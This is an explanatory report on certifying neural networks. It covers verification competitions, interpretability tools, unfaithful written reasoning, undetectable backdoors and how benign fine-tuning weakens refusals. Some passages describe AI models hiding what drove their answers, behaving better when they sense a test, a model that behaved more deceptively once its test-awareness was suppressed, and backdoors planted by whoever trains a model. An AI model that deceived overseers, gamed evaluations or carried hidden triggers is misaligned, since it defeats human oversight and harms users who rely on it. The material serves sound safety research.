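Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label. For the competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art among certifiably robust models. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the model with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

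| Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy, normal images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model from adversarial training has a robust accuracy of about 75%, more than twice the certified 35%. The verifier's time limit explains almost none of this gap, since the certified model would reach only 37% even if every undecided image were safe. The certified model itself is weaker because Kaulen trained it to keep its bounds narrow, which makes proofs easier but greatly reduces accuracy. The 75% is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A developer currently has to choose between a fairly accurate model without a proof and a provable model that mislabels over 40% of normal images.

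### Guarantees for language models

The proofs about sentences in safeNLP cover only a small network that classifies the output of a language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, sorts these lists into two classes. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another handles medical questions. To define the inputs that a proof covers, the designers reworded a sentence in many ways, using typing errors, changed words and paraphrases generated by a language model. They converted all the versions into lists of numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. A proof shows that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. It does not guarantee that a new paraphrase will fall inside the box, because the language model that does the conversion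 is outside the proof. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, so about 61% of the boxes contain at least one point that the network misclassifies, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence.

Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) deals with linear bounds for such products. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, then a − b + 1 and b − a + 1 are both valid upper limits for ab. At a = 1 and b = −1, the product is −1, but the first limit gives 3 while the second is exact. At a = −1 and b = 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. Earlier work always used the same kind of limit, whereas Liu and colleagues choose or combine the two to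 suit the case.

They tested this on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small language model. For most of the 1,400 tasks, their bounds were more precise than those of the earlier method. The models only classify text, and the guarantee covers small shifts in the numbers that represent selected words. Liu and colleagues say that transformer verification is still "at a very early stage". Their results do not extend to a chatbot that writes long answers, and correct answers would also be hard to define for such a system.

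### Properties that cannot be written down

A verifier can only check a property that someone has expressed in mathematics. Verification therefore faces the same problem Delseny and colleagues had when they tried and failed to define a pedestrian, because nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain one. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise it. Researchers instead verify robustness around individual images, where a person has already supplied the correct label.

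A certificate of this kind covers a single neighbourhood. The next photograph from a moving camera will usually differ from every certified one by far more than ε, even if it shows the same object. Some researchers define the region by a physical change instead. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, an indoor camera moves or turns, and the region includes every pixel value that can result. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are minute. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees.

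Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. One benchmark concerns a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the image that the controller would see. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can check the steering over a range of positions. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 60 queries. However, the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet taxiway at sunset if the generator cannot produce an image of one.

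### Computer arithmetic and faulty verifiers

Many proofs assume that a network's calculations are exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. A proof based on exact arithmetic might fail for an input very close to the boundary between two answers.

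Ladner and colleagues had to deal with rounding when they judged the competition. A tool might report a counterexample that violated the property in its own calculation but not when they ran the network themselves. They ran the network on every reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and did not penalise a tool if the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property. This makes the results reproducible, but they concede that it does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases. One of the tools, PyRAT, can take rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. A developer putting a network in an aircraft would need a proof that allows for the rounding on the computer installed there.

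Verifiers are also programs and can contain mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. To catch such errors, one benchmark uses 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions. The organisers eventually want tools to produce a proof whenever they claim that no counterexample exists. A certifier could then check the proof with a separate, simpler program instead of trusting the verifier.

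### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) that robustness certificates may create a false sense of safety. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but it does not show that the answer is right. Even an attacked image that the model mislabels can have a certificate. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular label with probability 0.75. With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5 and two classes, every image would get a certificate for a distance of about 0.34.

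In research this matters less, because certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled test images. In deployment, nobody knows the correct label. A certificate is still useful if the attacker can change the image by at most ε and the certified radius is larger than ε. The original image then lies inside the certified region and would have received the same label, so the attack cannot have changed the answer. But this protection depends on a limit that real attackers have no reason to respect. They can rotate the picture, put a sticker on the object or make a change that is small in a different norm. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because knowing where adversarial examples cannot be narrows the search. They recommend giving only trusted users access to certificates.

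They consider the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none, and accept that it can improve security. But they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other precautions, which would turn certificates into "security theater". They offer little evidence about how developers or buyers behave, so this part of the argument is a prediction. Their mathematical point is sound, and a certifier would have to account for it. A list of certified images is evidence about those images and changes of the stated kind, and cannot replace evidence that the model is accurate.

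The argument applies to certificates around individual inputs, not to verification in general. The collision-avoidance proofs cover whole classes of encounters, defined by distance, angle and speed. They do not rely on a correct label for a sample input, because the property being proved specifies what the advice must or must not be. An attacker who falsifies a sensor reading can still mislead the system, but cannot make the network break a proved rule for the readings it receives.

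Other proofs cover the whole region in which a small controller operates. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. A second network assigns each state of the drone a number that works like energy, and if this number falls at every step, the drone settles into a stable position. α,β-CROWN proved the required conditions for 68 of 80 ranges of this number and found counterexamples in the other 12. Another benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables. The queries test whether every state that a network marks as safe satisfies the safety limits, and whether a system that starts in such a state always remains in one. α,β-CROWN proved this for six networks and refuted it for six others.

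These results answer the main objection of Cullen and colleagues, but only for very small systems. The drone benchmark has 275 parameters, and the control tasks have at most about 4,000. Robustness is harder to prove for all inputs at once because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. Proofs about a network's advice also don't establish what the aircraft will do, and Katz and colleagues left open whether following the verified advice prevents collisions. The drone proofs depend on a small network that imitates the drone's motion, and engineers still have to measure how closely a real drone matches it.

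## Why a model's inner workings are hard to review

Verifiers can prove useful properties of small networks, but not yet of the large ones that interpret video or write text. Certifiers would like to review large networks the way reviewers check ordinary software, by reading the design to find mistakes that the tests missed. They can read almost nothing in a trained network this way. Researchers have built several tools to help, but none is reliable enough to replace a design review.

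### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people call a model opaque. The developer may keep it secret, the people examining it may lack the necessary training, or its weights may be unreadable even to experts with full access.

An aviation authority can overcome secrecy by withholding approval until the applicant hands over its documents, and inexperience by hiring specialists, but neither step makes a model's weights readable. A specialist who opens the file of a large network finds billions of numbers such as 0.0132, and each affects the output only in combination with the others. Looking at whole units instead of single weights helps little, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

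### What reviewers can no longer do

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers have only a limited ability to link requirements directly to a network's weights, because people cannot interpret the weights. In the landing-gear example, a reviewer can point to the line of code that compares the height with the threshold. If a runway detector must work in rain, no group of weights is dedicated to that requirement, because the weights that help it in rain also help it in fog and at night.

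Reviewers also lose their main way of finding unintended functions, because no weight traces to a requirement.

Finding the cause of a failure is also harder. Suppose a runway detector misses a wet runway at dusk. Engineers can run the image through the model again and record every calculation that led to the wrong answer. But they cannot tell from that record whether the problem was the reflections, the low contrast or a shortage of similar training images.

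The detector's engineers then cannot show that a repair removed the cause of an error. A programmer who corrects a faulty comparison can explain why the error will not return. The engineers can add images of wet runways at dusk to the training data and retrain the detector. If the new version does well on other such images, they know that these errors have become rarer, but not why. The detector may have learned to recognise wet tarmac, or it may now rely on the reflections of runway lights and fail when the lights are off.

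Developers can still trace where a model came from. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects them to document the whole path from raw data through training to the deployed model. That record can help an investigator find a batch of wrongly labelled images, for example, but it does not show which part of the model meets which requirement. EASA's guidance also mentions heatmaps as a way to explain vision systems.

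### How attribution maps work

These heatmaps come from feature attribution, which gives every input value a score for its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a map that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest method uses gradients, as adversarial attacks do, but of the model's output instead of its loss. Another multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, starts from a baseline b, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along a straight path to the actual image x:

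score of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs for the two images.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them, so it did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what the original network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

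Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which scores were positive and which were negative, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

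Multiplying by the pixel value partly explains why outlines remain. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore shows the digit even for a network that has learned nothing, and a reviewer could mistake this for evidence that the network relies on the right pixels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed. A failure in the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. The paper also notes that researchers generally do not know what the correct map would be.

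### Whether the maps are faithful

Researchers can check an attribution map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model does. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes an earlier benchmark that removed these pixels and retrained the models. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort this kind of test, so the benchmark's results are inconclusive.

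Integrated gradients also faces a mathematical objection, because its scores compare the actual input with a baseline and don't show how the output changes near the actual input. Suppose a model has one input and computes f(x) = 3x − 2x². With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the input correctly gets a score of +1. But raising the input to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, whereas a user might conclude from the positive score that it would raise the output.

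Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- If the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

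Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method. For any class of models about as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of beating random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, so a particular network may behave better, but Bilodeau and colleagues also observed failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They propose instead changing the input many times and recording what the model does. This works for a specific question, but it is a form of testing and has the same limits.

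In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested maps meant to show which parts of a chest X-ray a model relied on to answer a question. They divided each image into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and measured how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. A faithful map should be brightest where hiding a patch matters most. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the rank correlation between the map and the measured effect was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On a second set of X-rays, it was about +0.06. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little effect for a map to show.

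The researchers contrast these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers whose maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because one of the classifiers placed about 21% of its map inside the outlines, no more than the best version of MedGemma did.

Attribution maps can still give engineers ideas to test. One map highlighted the snow behind the wolves in images given to a classifier that researchers had deliberately trained badly. Engineers can test whether the snow matters by removing it and running the model again, and the result of that test, rather than the map, is the evidence for a certifier.

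### What sparse autoencoders recover

Mechanistic interpretability aims higher than attribution, because it tries to work out the computation inside the network. It starts from the idea of superposition. If that idea is right, a layer's outputs for any one input form a list of numbers x that is the sum of a few features from a very large stock. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It approximates x as

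x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction that stands for one feature and each z is the strength of that feature in this input. Training rewards a close match and penalises large strengths, so most of them are zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal terminology".

Nobody knows which features a real model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four leading types all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is a concern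 for safety reviewers because a rare dangerous behaviour may well depend on rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues also studied two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they kept at or near random values.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Held at or near random values |
|---|---|---|
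| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random autoencoder scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses. The features in trained autoencoders may still be meaningful, because one of the partly random versions had considerable room to learn: each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point.

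### What circuit tracing explains

Circuit tracing looks at how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features and traced which ones led to a given answer.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible trace alone, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then observed it.

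Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute model does not match the original exactly, and it leaves out how the original decides which earlier words to draw on. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure of a quarter does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they can explain.

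In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. No accepted measure of that fraction exists. They give the hypothetical example of a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. One could still exist in the other 70%. They want teams reporting such results to state exactly what they examined, for instance the connections with the top tenth of attribution scores.

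Even a careful explanation of a small network may need revising. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on an algebra task, for which researchers published one explanation in 2023 and a rival in 2024. In 2025, researchers found both incomplete and published a third. Reviewing a large model also takes a lot of computing time. Building the substitute for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger.

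Interpretability works better when researchers know what they are looking for. In one case that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a language model. Standard behavioural tests missed it, but other researchers could detect it from the activity inside the network.

Developers have begun to use these methods before they release models, but in the cases below the results added to the evidence without settling the decision. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it "experimented with interpretability methods" when it checked for problems such as sabotage. An Anthropic risk report lists "exploratory" interpretability work as one item in a longer safety argument. In April 2026 the company suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and the model behaved more deceptively. Anthropic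 considered this moderately concerning but released the model.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also output from the model and may not reflect what produced the answer, so a reviewer cannot rely on it as an explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning should say so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

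Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test also uses hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. Written reasoning may be more informative when a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps. However, both models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation too hard for it, along with a suggested answer. The model wrote steps that looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

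Some models now recognise when someone is testing them, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports increased signs of this. Such a model may behave better in a test than in use, which makes its test results weaker evidence. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out.

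### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Someone who trains a model could also use its opacity to hide something in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The company could then tell paying customers how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank's model approves the loan.

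For a model with two possible answers, +1 and −1, the definition has two parts. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

f(x′) = −f(x)

Without the key to the backdoor, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such backdoors provably exist in two settings, if certain problems in cryptography or computer science are as hard as most experts believe.

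| What the examiner can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on any inputs, but not look inside | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Two simple kinds: random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in random data are hard |

In the first setting, the examiner cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so testing cannot reveal the backdoor. In the second, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even an examiner who can read everything cannot find the backdoor with any efficient tool, including interpretability tools that nobody has invented yet. But the second result covers only models much simpler than current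 deep networks, and whether it extends to the usual ways of training those networks is an open question.

The theorem also limits robustness certificates. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in its output. Every input to the altered classifier would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient method could tell that classifier from a robust one. A correct verifier would never certify the altered classifier. If it were efficient and certified the unaltered one, it could be used to tell them apart. Any efficient, correct verifier must therefore nearly always fail to certify the unaltered classifier too.

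The strongest backdoors require control over something other than the training labels, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for triggering the backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult.

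A certifier therefore has reason to examine how the model was made as well as the finished product. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. This would take much more computation than ordinary training, and it works only if the client specifies the procedure. Retraining the model a little after delivery is not a dependable remedy, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

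### Medicines and pilots

Opacity may matter less if a model's record is good enough. Regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, such as general anaesthetics, and license pilots without examining how their brains work. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss computational reliabilism, the philosophical position that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system based on its history of correct outputs, along with validation, tests under varied conditions and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that these safeguards presuppose settled standards for using such systems, which hospitals and courts are still working out.

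The comparison with medicines supports approving models for some uses. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a side effect is rare enough to accept when the drug treats a serious illness. A hospital could judge a diagnostic model on similar evidence, though the trial would have to test whether doctors make better decisions with the model's help. The same kind of trial is useless for a flight control system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

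Less also changes between a medicine's trial and its use, because its molecules stay the same and human bodies work in much the same way from one year to the next. By contrast, eye-disease models that had performed equally well differed in accuracy when used with a new type of camera. Drug regulators have more than trial results to go on, since chemists can identify the substance and toxicologists can study its effects at different doses.

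Philosophers disagree about whether it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people, such as pilots. People often explain their own decisions poorly, so a pilot's ability to answer questions is only a modest advantage.

More importantly, an examiner can infer less from a short test of a network than from a short test of a pilot. Examiners know from long experience how human skills carry over, so they can infer that a pilot who handles an engine failure well in a simulator will probably handle a similar one over a different airport. This kind of inference is less reliable for a network, because adversarial examples show that a slight change to an input it handles correctly can make it fail. Every copy of the network also has the same flaws.

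Aviation has safeguards beyond the pilot's licence. Airliners carry two pilots, warning systems alert them to many mistakes, and airlines review data from ordinary flights, when no examiner is watching. The pilot analogy therefore supports approving an opaque model only where something else can catch its errors.

### Using models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Rudin rejects the choice between opaque models and unreliable explanations.

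Cynthia Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used. A reviewer can read the whole list in a minute, notice that it treats young men differently and object. COMPAS is opaque partly because its owner keeps it secret, so the example does not show that readable rules can match any neural network.

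Rudin's argument is strongest where the inputs have clear meanings, as in criminal records or many medical tables. There, a certifier could reasonably ask a developer to show that a readable model performs worse before accepting an opaque one. The argument is weaker for images, because no short list of rules about pixel values can find a runway. Rudin points to networks that label a picture by comparing its parts with examples from the training data. A reviewer can check whether the comparisons make sense, but an ordinary network still determines which parts count as similar, and its weights are as hard to read as any other network's.

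## How fine-tuning brings back vulnerabilities that had been fixed

Developers mostly repair a trained model by training it further. Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust, and safety training makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Both change weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose, the old fault can return without showing up in tests of the new task.

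### An example with two weights

For example, a model with two weights might answer "yes" when w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The input a = (−0.5, 1) should get "no", but with weights (1, 0.6) it scores −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so the model wrongly answers "yes". The developer fixes this by lowering the second weight to 0.4, and the input now scores −0.1.

A customer then fine-tunes the patched model on a harmless input, b = (0.2, 1), whose correct answer is "yes". The model already gets b right, but training usually keeps pushing scores further in the right direction. Here, this step adds 0.2·b to the weights.

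| Stage | Weights | Score of a (should be negative) | Score of b (should be positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After the patch | (1, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| After fine-tuning on b | (1.04, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.808 |

The error on a is back. The customer's own test shows only that the model gets b right, as it did all along.

Adding 0.2·b to the weights changes the score of a by 0.2 × (a·b). Since a·b = 0.9, the score rises by 0.18, more than the 0.1 margin the patch had left. The patch would still have worked if a·b had been zero or negative. In a deep network, roughly the same rule holds for small training steps, with a and b replaced by the gradients of their scores with respect to the weights. People cannot tell from the two inputs how much these gradients overlap.

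A stronger patch only delays the problem. With weights (1, 0.2), a scores −0.3. One round of fine-tuning on b raises the score to −0.12, and a second identical round raises it to 0.06.

### Forgetting, lifted suppression and new faults

Fine-tuning can damage a model in three ways. It can make the model lose something it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can bring back a behaviour that an earlier repair had only suppressed. It can also create a fault that the model never had. A developer has to teach a forgotten skill again, but a little training may restore a suppression. Tests written for old faults can miss a new one.

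*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives an example of forgetting. An image classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on that dataset after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the new training, a technique called replay, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not preserve the model's extra robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images. A developer who checks only accuracy on the old task could miss this loss of robustness.

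### Robustness lost in image models

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) studied which layers make a classifier robust. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87.25% of ordinary pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 45.84% at ε = 8/255. They divided its layers into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on ordinary pictures. Robust accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

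Resetting a block erases what it had learned, so this test is harsher than normal fine-tuning. *CARTL* (2021) covers the more usual case, in which developers adapt a robust classifier to a new set of pictures. As the researchers fine-tuned more layers, accuracy on the new pictures kept rising, but robustness fell to almost nothing.

The simplest protection is to freeze every layer except the last. Shafahi and colleagues did this with an ImageNet model that had a robust accuracy of about 27% at ε = 5/255, turning it into a CIFAR-10 classifier without any adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The new classifier's robust accuracy was 22.66%, compared with 0.01% for one built the same way from an ordinary ImageNet model. It classified 88.33% of normal images correctly, about two percentage points fewer than the classifier built from the ordinary model. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust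 accuracy of 53.11%, so freezing saves computation but protects much less.

Another method, learning without forgetting, retrains all the layers but penalises changes in the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Shafahi and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 classifier by about two points while preserving its robustness. *BIRD* (2025) points out that such methods assume the old robust features are also useful for the new task, which is true only if the original training data was large and varied.

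A developer can also start with an ordinary model and use adversarial training during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that accuracy then often falls well below that of standard fine-tuning, even for small perturbations, because the model takes much longer to learn the new task. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studied fine-tuning a model whenever a new type of attack appears. It found that adding a penalty to keep the model's outputs stable generally made the model more robust, but lowered its accuracy on normal images.

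Even ordinary models gain and then lose some robustness during fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked this in 231 models, using attacks that could change the images only slightly, by at most 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, in which a network learns fragile features to gain the last points of accuracy. A developer who measured only accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the loss of robustness.

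By contrast, Li and colleagues found that robustness to natural changes, such as a new drawing style or camera angle, stayed fairly stable and closely followed accuracy. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues fine-tuned models on one unusual kind of picture and tested them on others. A model first trained on ImageNet alone gained 1.3 points on average. Models first trained on about two billion captioned web images started out more robust, but lost so much that they ended up less robust than models with less initial training. Starting from the strongest available model therefore does not guarantee a robust product.

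### Refusals lost in language models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chatbot's refusals. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst grade.

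| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer chat models on benign data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, while the nine lightly fine-tuned versions that met this threshold complied with 34% to 59%.

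The type of data made a large difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in every chat model in the main experiment, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points, so a developer cannot predict the damage from the training data alone.

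### Whether the model has forgotten what is harmful

Safety training seems to act mainly on the opening of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models' predictions for each word of a harmful answer with those of the same models before safety training. The predictions differed greatly for the first few words and only slightly after that. They also made the versions without safety training begin their replies with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For Llama-2-7B, this alone reduced the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

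If safety depends so heavily on a few words, even a small change from fine-tuning can weaken it. Training on everyday instructions teaches a model to start answering at once, which competes with the habit of starting with a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including a tendency to revert toward the much larger body of text used in the model's initial training.

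Fine-tuned models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even when their refusals have weakened. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which sort inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of a layer's outputs. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Slightly later, at the last position before the reply begins, the gap between the two classes shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

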